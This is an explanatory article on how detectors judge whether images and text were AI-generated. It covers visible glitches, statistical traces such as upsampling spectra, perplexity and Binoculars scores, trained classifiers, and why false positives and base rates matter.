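# Detecting AI-generated images and text by their missing authorial decisions

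## What kinds of evidence can show that a work was generated?

AI-generated images and text are works that an AI model, called the generator, produces in response to a prompt. The prompt is the request and any other material a person gives the model. A detector is a program or person that judges whether a work came from a generator. Teachers run detectors on essays, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the web AI wrote. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of the company's tools alone at 4 billion images a week.

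Most detectors look for visible errors or statistical patterns. Another approach is to judge whether each detail seems to have been chosen for a reason that fits the rest of the work. One might expect generated work to fail this test because of how generators fill in details.

### How generators work

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The study found that", for example, a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The model learned these probabilities by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. A setting called temperature controls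 how often the software draws less likely tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary, in which "The dog chased" is followed by "cat" with probability 0.66, "ball" with 0.24 and "car" with 0.10. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "cat" above 0.85. Always taking the likeliest token makes the prose dull and repetitive, while unrestricted drawing makes it incoherent, so most models run somewhere in between.

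Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, so the rough layout appears first and the fine detail later. The prompt, converted into numbers, steers each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train these generators by gradually adding noise to real pictures and fitting a network that can reverse the process. In a common variant called flow matching, each generation step moves the picture towards the average of the clean images consistent with both the current noisy picture and the prompt, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains. Other systems predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) also describes hybrids, in which one model generates a plan of the contents and a diffusion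 model renders the picture.

A prompt determines only part of what an image or text generator produces. Someone who types twenty words and gets back a thousand-word story has chosen a few of its details, and the rest come from learned probabilities and random draws.

### Evidence in the work itself

A glitch is a visible error that a competent human maker would not make, such as a sixth finger or a shop sign with letters that don't spell anything. Anyone can spot one without equipment, but glitches are weaker proof than they seem because people also see them where there are none. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes a test in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked 11,000 people to sort fifty pictures into human and AI work. 60% of participants judged Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* (1827), which has a Greek inscription that looks like gibberish to an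 English reader, to be AI. A few others insisted that the anatomy in a painting from 1515 was so bad that only AI could have produced it.

A statistical regularity is a measurable pattern that is more common in generated work than in human work, whether or not anyone can see it. A common example is an essay in which a language model would have ranked almost every word near the top of its predictions. Such an essay has low perplexity, meaning that its words are predictable to a language model. Images have regularities too. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes faint checkerboard patterns that an older family of generators left when enlarging an image.

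Regularities can mislead because human work can share them. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that people writing in a second language or in a technical field often choose predictable words. He recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so the essays looked more human to the detectors after AI had edited them. Newer detectors may do better, but people still write predictable prose.

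The remaining kind of evidence is a missing authorial decision. An authorial decision is the choice of one detail over others for a reason connected to the rest of the work or its purpose. A decision looks missing when a detail is there, often in sharp focus, and an observer can find no such reason for it. Alexander's friend Ilzo, a digital artist, gave an example while trying an early version of his test. She was looking at an AI image of a ruined gateway, which Alexander liked. She noticed that the left column has a sort of door with a massive structure above it, while the right column has two and a half arches that trail off. Disks that seem meant to match differ in size and colour. The ornaments do not resemble anything, or even a worn-down version of anything. Real ruins can be lopsided, so none of this is an error in the way that a sixth finger is. Ilzo complained that in real pictures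 "the details have logic to them", and added that human artists tend to leave a detail vague if they have not worked it out.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge discusses AI art through the example of a commentator who can explain why the width of a suit's lapels varies by decade, or how a tie knot relates to the politics of its time. Someone who knows these reasons can learn about the wearer's world from the lapel. Still, one artist's reading of one gateway is weak evidence, and an observer can easily miss the maker's reason for a choice.

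A company adds watermarks and provenance records to a work, so they are a different kind of evidence from signs found in its content. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a standard record of origin in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark called SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that even a reliable detector would typically leave the exact origin of a work unknown.

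### What counts as generated

A lot of writing is only partly generated. A person may draft an essay and have a model fix the grammar, or supply an outline and let the model write the sentences. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) distinguishes six levels of AI involvement: none, autocomplete, a short prompt, a detailed prompt, an extended conversation, and a structured process with many steps. *MixDetect* (2026) instead measures the amount of AI editing by multiplying its breadth by its intensity, so light editing of a whole text can score about the same as heavy rewriting of a few passages.

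The share of words that came from a machine may be the wrong measure for an approach based on authorial decisions. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) separates two ways of producing a news article. In heavy rewriting, the model restructures sentences and paragraphs but has to preserve every fact. In full generation, the model receives a brief introduction, then selects and organises the content itself. Nearly all the wording could be the model's in both cases, but in the rewritten article a journalist still chose what to report. Similarly, if a model translates a human author's short story, the author still chose to put the broken teacup on the first page.

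Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the definition of AI-generated text matters. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged each edit, prompt and model response, and kept 362 texts, most of them written jointly with AI. On average, about half of a text's tokens came from AI, and the writing switched between human and AI about 23 times. Whether such a text counts as generated depends on the threshold. A text with 30% AI tokens would count as generated if the threshold were 10%, but as human if it were 50%.

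The choice of target also affects how good a detector looks, so an accuracy figure means little unless the target is stated. Dycke and colleagues scored detectors on F1, which combines the share of targets a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right (1 is perfect). Pangram, a commercial detector, scored 0.93 at finding documents that were at least half AI, but 0.25 at finding AI sentences that came from requests for more than language polishing. The second task is closer to what a university would want to know.

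### How often a detector is wrong

A detector typically scores a work, and somebody sets the threshold above which it is flagged. Fortune (2025) describes this as the basic workflow for text and adds that people who use AI writing tools heavily can also be accurate judges, although this expertise is not widespread.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-made works it wrongly flags as generated, and its detection rate is the share of generated works it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a work can raise both rates but never reduces either. *AEyeDE* (2026) therefore reports the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, on the grounds that a false accusation is unacceptable in academic and forensic settings.

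AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random generated work above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can also be used for single words. *MixDetect* reports an AUROC of 0.885 for locating AI-edited words, which means that, given one edited and one unedited word, the detector scores the edited one higher about 88 times in 100. A detector with a decent AUROC can still have a very bad threshold. In Dycke and colleagues' data, a simple detector that relies on how highly a language model ranks each word had an AUROC of 0.825 for majority-AI documents, but in their comparison of definitions it flagged almost 99% of the documents that counted as human.

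Some error is unavoidable however good the detector. Schnell supposes that human and AI texts are equally common and that an ideal detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. The smallest average error it can reach is

$$R_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if they produce the same texts with the same probabilities and 1 if no text could come from both. At $TV = 0.8$, the best possible detector is still wrong about one text in ten. A cleverer algorithm can get closer to this limit but cannot beat it, and a generator whose output moves closer to human writing makes the limit worse for everyone.

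How strongly a flag indicates that a work was generated also depends on the base rate, the share of works that were generated to begin with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 works came from a generator, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 human works. It flags 90 generated works and 45 human ones. With no other evidence, a flagged work therefore has a two in three chance of being generated, well below the 90% or 95% that someone might infer from the detector's error rates. If half of the 1,000 works were generated, the same detector would flag 450 generated works and 25 human ones, and about 95% of its flags would be right.

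*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a detector that combines several image detectors and calculated that about 87% of its alerts would be false if 1% of the images in a stream were synthetic. The false-positive rate used in such a calculation may be too low. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text and found higher rates on actual web pages, possibly because site templates triggered the detector. The rate also depends on what counts as "generated". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested commercial detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. False positives were rare when only the label "AI" counted. For one detector, GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised the rate by an order of magnitude.

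### The claim about better generators

Base rates and thresholds affect every detector, but the kinds of evidence may differ in how long they stay useful. Developers can train glitches away. Garbled lettering used to be a standard giveaway, but OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists dense text among the things the model had become much better at. Regularities shift because even a minor change to a generator can alter the statistical fingerprint in its images, as *INSIGHT* notes.

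Missing decisions might be different, because better generators could remove glitches and shift regularities without supplying decisions that nobody made. A better generator fills the gaps in a prompt with more plausible details, but a detail can be plausible without anyone having had a reason to choose it. The person who typed twenty words still made only the choices in those words. The claim that missing decisions are different still needs to be examined, because the generator could do the choosing. The same OpenAI document describes a "thinking mode" that reasons and searches the web before producing a picture from a basic prompt. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the lack of original meaning in AI pictures may start to fade as models get stronger. If planning inside a generator gives details reasons that hold together across a whole work, an observer may find nothing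 missing.

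## How do detectors find generated images?

People look for visible glitches in an image, while programs mostly measure statistical regularities too faint to see. Most of these regularities come from a particular step in how a generator builds a picture or a camera takes one.

### Visible glitches

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sort the visible errors in generated pictures of people into five categories:

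- Anatomical errors, such as extra fingers, a neck that is far too long, or two people whose bodies merge.
- Stylistic artifacts, such as waxy skin or an everyday scene with the lighting of a film still.
- Functional errors, meaning objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings. Garbled lettering also belongs here.
- Violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions.
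- Sociocultural errors, meaning scenes that could happen but probably wouldn't, such as two Japanese businessmen hugging at work.

The team, most of them at Northwestern University, then tested how well people can tell such pictures from photographs. They collected 149 real photographs, used Midjourney (versions 5 and 6), Adobe Firefly Image 2 and Stable Diffusion to make more than 3,000 pictures of similar scenes, and kept the 450 that looked most realistic. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 visitors to a public website judged these 599 pictures about 540,000 times. The whole experiment, including other phases and pictures, had 50,444 participants. The site showed the right answer after each judgment. From the sixth picture on, it also randomly set how long people could look, from one second to no limit.

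Participants were right about generated pictures 76% of the time and about real photographs 74% of the time. These figures leave out 72 pictures, nearly all of them generated, that more than 90% of viewers got right. Matthew Groh, who led the research, called the result "halfway between random guessing and perfect identification" (Kellogg Insight, *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, 2025). Accuracy on generated pictures rose from 72% when participants looked for one second to 82% when they looked for twenty.

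People didn't always look where the errors were. The researchers annotated the 218 generated pictures that viewers found hardest and found functional errors in 59% of them and anatomical errors in 51%. Yet 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned function. A language model sorted the comments, so these shares are approximate. Functional errors are often away from the main subject, and spotting them takes some familiarity with the object. Extra viewing time helped most with these errors. They come closest to the missing decisions in the picture of the ruined gateway, but they are still glitches, such as a backpack strap merging into a denim jacket, which is impossible.

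A person can also get a picture with fewer glitches than the generator's average output by choosing from a dozen attempts. In a later phase, the team took 39 of their prompts, generated at least 11 new pictures from each and used all of them. The hand-picked originals were harder to identify as AI-generated than 84% of the new pictures.

Real photographs can seem to have glitches too. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) includes a real photograph of Joe Biden eating ice cream in which his eyes look black and hollow only because the resolution is low. Low resolution can also hide errors. The guide compares a generated image of Biden with a generated face that blends Biden and Donald Trump. The two differ visibly at full size, but look much more like the same man at one eighth of the resolution.

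All of this describes generators from 2024. The evidence on current ones is thinner, and suggests that glitches are less obvious but still occur. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, studied GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 and write that detection is no longer a matter of spotting the obvious artifacts of early generators. Lettering has also improved, as noted above. But Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and still had to screen them for incomplete content and poor visual quality. Their screening doesn't show whether hands, lettering or shadows cause most of the remaining problems.

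There is also some evidence of implausible scenes. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) used a model to caption generated images, and the captions often described impossible scenes, such as a bus flying through the air. This is weak evidence about current generators because the detector's training images came from Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, and a caption can be wrong or describe something the prompt asked for.

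Most detection programs rely on traces that nobody can see. Developers have less reason to remove these traces than errors that their customers can see.

### Periodic patterns from upsampling

Many generators create a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it, which is called upsampling. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) explain in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* why upsampling leaves a trace in the output of GANs (generative adversarial networks), the older family of generators that produced the checkerboard patterns in *INSIGHT*. To double the resolution, the network inserts a zero after every value and then fills each gap with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

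A strip of flat grey might have the values 5, 5, 5, 5. Inserting a zero after each value gives 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, the finest stripe a row of pixels can hold. If each neighbour has a weight of exactly 0.5, every gap fills with a 5 and the stripe vanishes. But the network learns its weights in training, which doesn't guarantee that they cancel the stripe exactly. With a weight of 0.48, the gaps fill with 4.8 and a faint stripe remains.

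A Fourier spectrum makes such stripes easy to find. It treats an image as a sum of waves and shows how strong each wave is, from broad ones (gradual shading) to fine ones (edges and texture). For a row of $N$ values $x(n)$, the coefficient of wave $k$ is

$$X(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

Once the zeros are in, the row has $2N$ values, but only the original ones contribute to the sum:

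$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k (2n) / 2N} = X(k), \qquad k = 0, \ldots, 2N-1$$

Since $X(k)$ repeats every $N$ steps, the longer row's spectrum contains two copies of the old one. The extra copy puts strong waves at frequencies where an enlarged picture should have almost none. The weighted sum is supposed to suppress these waves, but too little suppression leaves bright spots in the spectrum, and too much makes the picture look blurred.

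Zhang and colleagues tested this on CycleGAN, a generator that can turn a photograph of a zebra into one of a horse. They trained one classifier on pixels and another on spectra, using only the horse pictures, and tested both on 14 kinds of subject. The pixel classifier averaged 81.2% accuracy and the spectrum classifier 92.9%, presumably because upsampling leaves much the same trace whatever the picture shows.

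The method depends on fine detail. When the researchers trained on pictures of apples instead, the spectrum classifier fell to 57.1%, below the pixel classifier. Heavy compression had removed much of the fine detail from the original apple pictures. JPEG compression saves space largely by rounding away the fine waves that contain the trace. Resizing recalculates each pixel from several others, so stripes change spacing or average out.

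Another spectral trace appears in the finest waves. In natural images, waves get steadily weaker as they get finer. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) reports that Dzanic and colleagues found that in generated images of the time, the strength levelled off at the finest waves. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) attributes such distortions to the two common ways of upsampling and adds a training penalty that compensates for them, so this trace could be removed almost as soon as researchers had described it.

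### Noise without a camera

The light-sensitive cells in a camera's sensor differ slightly in sensitivity because manufacturing is imperfect, so every photograph from one camera carries the same faint pattern of pixels that are a little too bright or too dark. To recover the pattern, an analyst smooths many photographs from that camera, subtracts each smoothed version from its original and averages the differences, which removes what is left of the scenes and keeps the sensor's pattern.

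A fully generated image never passed through a camera sensor. A generator trained on photographs can produce convincing grain, but the grain won't match any particular camera. The test is most useful when someone claims that a specific camera took the picture. Otherwise a missing sensor pattern proves little, since a painting made on a tablet lacks one too. Resizing also breaks the alignment between the picture's pixels and the sensor's cells, and JPEG compression discards much of the pattern along with other fine detail.

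Some detectors learn how noise in photographs differs in general from noise in generated images, rather than learning the noise of an individual camera. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) compares ten existing detectors, including one of this kind. That detector separated DALL·E 3 images from one collection of photographs with an AUROC of 0.995. On a second set of DALL·E 3 images and photographs, its AUROC was 0.002, meaning it almost always rated the photographs as more likely to be generated than the DALL·E 3 images. The researchers suggest that JPEG compression may explain swings like this. The second set came from a collection of uncompressed files, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise compression.

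### Reconstruction

Reconstruction methods run the suspect image through parts of an image generator and measure how much it changes. In latent diffusion, a common design, the generator removes noise from a compact numerical version of the picture, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. An encoder converts pixels into the compact version, and the encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder.

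AEROBLADE encodes the suspect image, decodes it again and compares the result with the original. A generated image changes little because it already came from a decoder, while a photograph changes more because it contains detail that the decoder can't reproduce. A related method, DIRE, runs the whole diffusion process, turning the image into noise and regenerating it. A trained classifier then classifies the difference between the original and the regenerated version.

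The method works best when the model it uses matches the generator. In Cozzolino and colleagues' tests, AEROBLADE reached an AUROC of at least 0.969 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but no more than 0.593 on DALL·E 2. Other tests found it less reliable, even on Stable Diffusion. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.835 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.595 on Midjourney. In *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026), its accuracy on an early Stable Diffusion was 37%, worse than chance, while DIRE reached 98.9% on the same images. DIRE's results also vary widely, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.476 in Cozzolino and colleagues' two DALL·E 3 tests, a swing similar to the noise-based detector's.

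Editing a generated image can make it reconstruct as badly as a photograph, because the edits leave marks that no decoder would have produced. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects detection, using images from 42 generators. They applied one to five random edits to each test image, such as blurring, adding noise or compressing it repeatedly. On their validation images, the edits lowered the AUROC of a version of DIRE retrained on their own data from 0.984 to 0.801.

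### Coding cost

Cozzolino and colleagues' own method needs no generated images for training. It relies on software that compresses photographs without losing anything. Such software predicts each pixel from its surroundings and stores only what the prediction missed, so a predictable pixel costs few bits and a surprising one costs many. (One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely options holds.)

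The method shrinks the image by averaging each block of four pixels into one. A network trained only on real photographs then predicts the full-size pixels from the small version, giving a probability $P$ to each of the 256 possible values. From these probabilities the method calculates what each pixel actually cost and what it should have cost on average:

$$\text{actual} = -\log_2 P(\text{true value}), \qquad \text{expected} = -\sum_{v} P(v) \log_2 P(v)$$

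Suppose the network gives a pixel a 90% chance of being light and a 10% chance of being dark. Encoding a light pixel takes 0.15 bits and encoding a dark one takes 3.32, so the expected length is 0.47 bits. If the image is a photograph and the network's probabilities are accurate for photographs, about one such pixel in ten will be dark and the actual length will average 0.47 bits too. If a generator makes three in ten of them dark, the average rises to 1.10 bits. The gap of 0.63 bits suggests that the image doesn't follow the statistics of photographs.

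A photograph of a crowd takes far more bits to store than one of a clear sky, and in the researchers' tests neither the actual nor the expected number of bits separated real from generated images well on its own. The gap between the two did, but only at full resolution. Images from one generator, GLIDE, tended to need fewer bits than expected. The researchers had not predicted this, so they also tested the size of the gap regardless of its direction. A perplexity test for text treats predictable writing as a sign of AI, whereas this method can flag an image whose pixels are either more or less predictable than expected.

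Across 30 test sets, the best version of the method averaged an AUROC of 0.900. The strongest of the ten existing detectors averaged 0.894, but its results varied more. The new method's weak point is its assumption that real photographs look the way the network predicts, because compression and resizing alter their fine detail. Cozzolino and colleagues warn that the statistics may be unreliable for heavily compressed or resized images, which include much of what people see online.

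### Trained classifiers

A developer can also train a neural network on many real and generated images and let it learn whatever separates them, without starting from a known trace. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested how well a detector trained on one generator's images works on those from others. They trained a standard network on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a generator called ProGAN, and tested it on 11 generators. They scored it by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones (here 50% is chance). It scored 98.5% on StyleGAN and 90.8% on average. Blurring and compressing some of the training images raised its score on BigGAN from 72.2% to 88.2%.

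The result suggested that the generators of the time shared flaws. But the researchers warned that a detector built for one technique would probably stop working as generators changed, and this soon happened with diffusion models. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports that Wang and colleagues' detector was 51.7% accurate on images from an early latent diffusion model, where guessing would get 50%. Among newer detectors, NPR, which measures upsampling traces in neighbouring pixels, scored 98.8% on that model's images, and AIDE scored 98.2%.

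Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on AIGI-26, a benchmark of 253,200 images, half of them real. Most performed close to chance. On the benchmark's 2025 and 2026 generators, the published versions of NPR and AIDE were 51.8% and 49.7% accurate. AIDE recognised 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the generated ones, so it labelled almost everything real. Changing the threshold wouldn't have made these detectors reliable, because none had an average precision above 59.2%.

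Retraining on just 12,660 images from the same 26 generators changed this. Wang and colleagues' old design rose from 52.8% to 84.8%, so the design was still usable but its training was out of date. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four detectors. The results for FLUX1, Qwen-2512 and Sora, which were not among the 26 generators, show whether a retrained detector can handle a generator missing from its new training set. MAFDNet is Ding and colleagues' own design, which combines fixed filters for texture and colour with Fourier measurements.

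| Detector | 26 generators, before retraining | Same 26, after retraining | FLUX1 (unfamiliar) | Qwen-2512 (unfamiliar) | Sora (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 49.7 | 87.1 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 69.0 |
| LTD | 50.0 | 87.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| IAPL | 38.8 | 82.8 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 70.1 |

AIDE and LTD look excellent on familiar generators but nearly useless on FLUX1 and Qwen-2512. MAFDNet's score drops less, but still by 7 to 18 points.

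Unfamiliar generators are only part of the reason. FLUX1 and Qwen-2512 come from a separate benchmark called DailyBench, which has its own real images. After retraining, LTD caught 94% of the generated images across that benchmark but recognised only 9.9% of the real ones, whereas before it had called almost everything real. It seems to have learned what was typical of the real images in its training set and to have treated other real images as fakes, which is a worse error than missing fakes for someone whose own photograph is under suspicion.

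A generator's age doesn't fully predict how hard its images are to detect. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the B-Free detector scored 98.9% on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 72.1% on the newer GPT-Image-2, but it scored 92.9% on Nano Banana Pro and 96.9% on Seedream, which are also newer. Training a detector on one modern generator may not help it much with another. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), which covers only scientific figures, a detector trained on figures from Nano Banana correctly classified 97.57% of figures from that generator and 28.40% of figures from a GPT model.

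Variety in the training images seems to matter more than quantity. *SSAFE* (2026) trained the same kind of detector on different collections and tested it on images from Nano Banana. The detector scored 41.7% when trained on 288,000 images made by two generation methods, and 98.7% when trained on 10,000 carefully chosen images from eight methods. On Flux 1.1 Pro, however, it scored lower with the smaller collection (90.8%) than with the larger one (95.2%). In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) also argue that more data isn't enough when it covers too little of what generators can produce. They steer a generator towards realistic images that the detector gets wrong, then train the detector on those images.

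Editing also makes trained classifiers perform worse. Gushchin and colleagues report that a detector called RINE had an AUROC of 0.973 on GenImage, an older benchmark, 0.547 on a difficult set of recent images, and 0.443 on the same set after random edits. Retraining on 1.1 million images helped, but the best retrained detector still reached only 0.752 on the edited set. Much of the decline came from detectors wrongly flagging real photographs after they were edited.

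The same team tested 18 general-purpose vision-language models that had no special training for the task. These models can describe what a picture shows, so they might notice an implausible object as a person would. The best reached an AUROC of 0.734 on the difficult images, and none exceeded 0.622 on the edited versions.

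## How do detectors find generated text?

A text has far less hidden detail than an image, so text detectors rely on the words and their order. Early detectors calculated how predictable the words were to a language model. The main commercial detectors now use neural networks trained on large collections of human and generated texts.

### Perplexity

Words can be costed in bits just as pixels can. A word to which a language model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 costs 4. (Strictly the model works with tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.) Researchers call this cost the word's surprisal. Perplexity converts the average surprisal of a text's $n$ words back into a number of options:

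$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})}$$

Here is the calculation for two texts of four words each.

| Text | Probabilities of the words | Cost in bits | Total | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5 | 1.25 | about 2.4 |
| B | 1/2, 1/16, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 10 | 2.5 | about 5.7 |

On average, predicting each word of text B was as hard as guessing among 5.7 equally likely words. Generators mostly pick high-probability words, so their output tends to resemble text A. The simplest detector flags every text with a perplexity below some threshold, such as 4.

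But people also write predictable prose, often for good reasons. A cook who has written "Preheat the oven" will probably continue with "to" and a temperature. A lawyer may reuse a standard clause because courts have already settled what it means. If either text has a perplexity of 2.4, the detector flags it. Lowering the threshold to 2 would prevent this, but the detector would also miss any generated text that resembles A. Famous documents can also look generated because they appeared many times in the model's training data, so the model predicts them almost word for word.

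The detectors that wrongly flagged many essays by non-native speakers had the same problem. *GPTZero AI Detector Review for 2026* reports that GPTZero later changed its detector, which then misclassified only 1 of the same 91 essays. That is a big improvement, but the essays were already public, so new ones would be a better test.

A plain threshold also misses some generated text. If someone asks for a story about a beekeeper who repairs submarines, the prompt makes "submarine" a likely word for the generator. A detector scores the story without the prompt, so the word looks surprising and the story looks human-written.

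### Comparing a text with its alternatives

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by comparing a text with altered versions of itself. A second model blanks out short stretches of the text and fills them in differently, many times over. The detector then calculates how much less probable the rewrites $\tilde{x}$ are, on average, than the original $x$:

$$d(x) = \log_2 P(x) - \operatorname{average}_{\tilde{x}}\,\log_2 P(\tilde{x})$$

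A generated text consists of words that a model rated as likely, so most changes make it less probable. A human writer didn't pick words that way, so changes usually affect the probability less and sometimes raise it. Suppose a generated passage takes 200 bits to encode and its rewrites average 215, so $d = 15$. If a human passage takes 300 bits and its rewrites average 302, $d = 2$. The submarines matter less here because most of the rewrites still contain them.

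Scoring dozens of rewrites is slow. Fast-DetectGPT instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to alternative words at each position, which takes a single pass through the text:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{expected cost} - \text{actual cost}}{\text{standard deviation of the cost}}$$

Fast-DetectGPT's method is similar to the one Cozzolino and colleagues use on pixels, except that it treats a text as suspicious only if the text is more probable than expected under a language model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) describes Fast-DetectGPT as more accurate and more efficient than DetectGPT.

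Binoculars, from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), uses two similar language models. The first measures the average surprisal of the actual words. The detector divides this by the average surprisal that the first model would assign to words drawn from the second model's predictions at the same positions:

$$B = \frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2 P_1(w_i)}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_v P_2(v)\,\log_2 P_1(v)}$$

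Here $v$ runs over every word in the vocabulary, and all the probabilities depend on the preceding text. The top line is the logarithm of the perplexity. A low ratio means that the text is more predictable than expected from its context, which suggests that a generator wrote it.

Suppose text A is the recipe and averages 1.25 bits a word. Recipes are predictable, so words drawn from the second model would average 1.2 bits. The ratio is 1.04, so the recipe looks human. Suppose text B is the beekeeper story and averages 2.5 bits a word. Its subject is so odd that words drawn from the second model would average 3.2 bits. The ratio is 0.78, so the story looks generated even though its perplexity is more than twice the recipe's. Someone still has to choose a threshold. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) ran Binoculars with both thresholds its developers recommend, one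 for overall accuracy and one for few false positives.

Both methods were important steps, but they have done badly on recent generators. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on five kinds of writing, with 1,000 human and 1,000 generated texts of each kind. The generated texts came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 41.9% of the generated essays, 22.4% of the creative writing, less than 2% of the paper reviews and product reviews, and none of the scientific abstracts, where its AUROC was 0.40, worse than chance. Fast-DetectGPT caught 33% of the essays and 4.4% of the abstracts.

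These figures come from a competitor, whose team ran Binoculars on two versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023. The team blames the poor results partly on scoring models that no longer resemble current generators. Results were better in *NormDetect* (2026), which covers web text. Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3% of generated documents there and wrongly flagged 21 of 7,521 human ones, or 0.28%. A detector like that could help estimate how much of the web is generated, though it misses about four in ten generated documents.

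Researchers are also making these methods more like trained classifiers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaDetectGPT* that log-probabilities alone may not be the best signal. Their method learns from training data how to use them better.

### How surprisal varies through a text

Perplexity is based on an average, so it doesn't measure how much the words vary. Text B's words take 1, 4, 2 and 3 bits to encode. A text whose words take 2, 3, 3 and 2 bits has the same perplexity, but its variance is 0.25 instead of 1.25. GPTZero became known for combining perplexity with burstiness, a measure of this variation, on the theory that human sentences vary more than generated ones.

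The order of the surprisal values also matters. If text B's values came as 1, 2, 3 and 4, their variance would still be 1.25, but they would rise steadily instead of jumping about. The average squared change from one word to the next is 4.67 for the original order and 1 for the steady one. *GPT-who* (2023) builds a detector from several measures of this kind. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method called SurpMark, which summarises how surprisal changes through a passage and compares the result with fixed human and machine references. Its developers designed it for cases where the scoring model differs from the unknown generator.

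These measures add information but don't remove the main cause of false positives, because formulaic writing tends to be uniform as well as predictable. The GPTZero review makes the same point about second-language writing.

### Trained classifiers

Trained classifiers for text work much like those for images. Developers label a large collection of texts as human or generated, and a neural network outputs a probability for each label. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is measured in bits and rises as the probability of the correct label falls. If the network gives a human essay a 90% chance of being generated, the correct label has a probability of 10% and the loss is 3.3 bits. If it lowers that chance to 10%, the loss falls to 0.15 bits.

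Most of the difficulty is in choosing the training texts. If all the human examples were news reports and all the generated ones were school essays, a network could get a perfect score by distinguishing news from essays. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) addresses this with "synthetic mirrors". For each human text, a generator writes a counterpart on the same subject and of similar length, so the network can't use subject or length to tell them apart.

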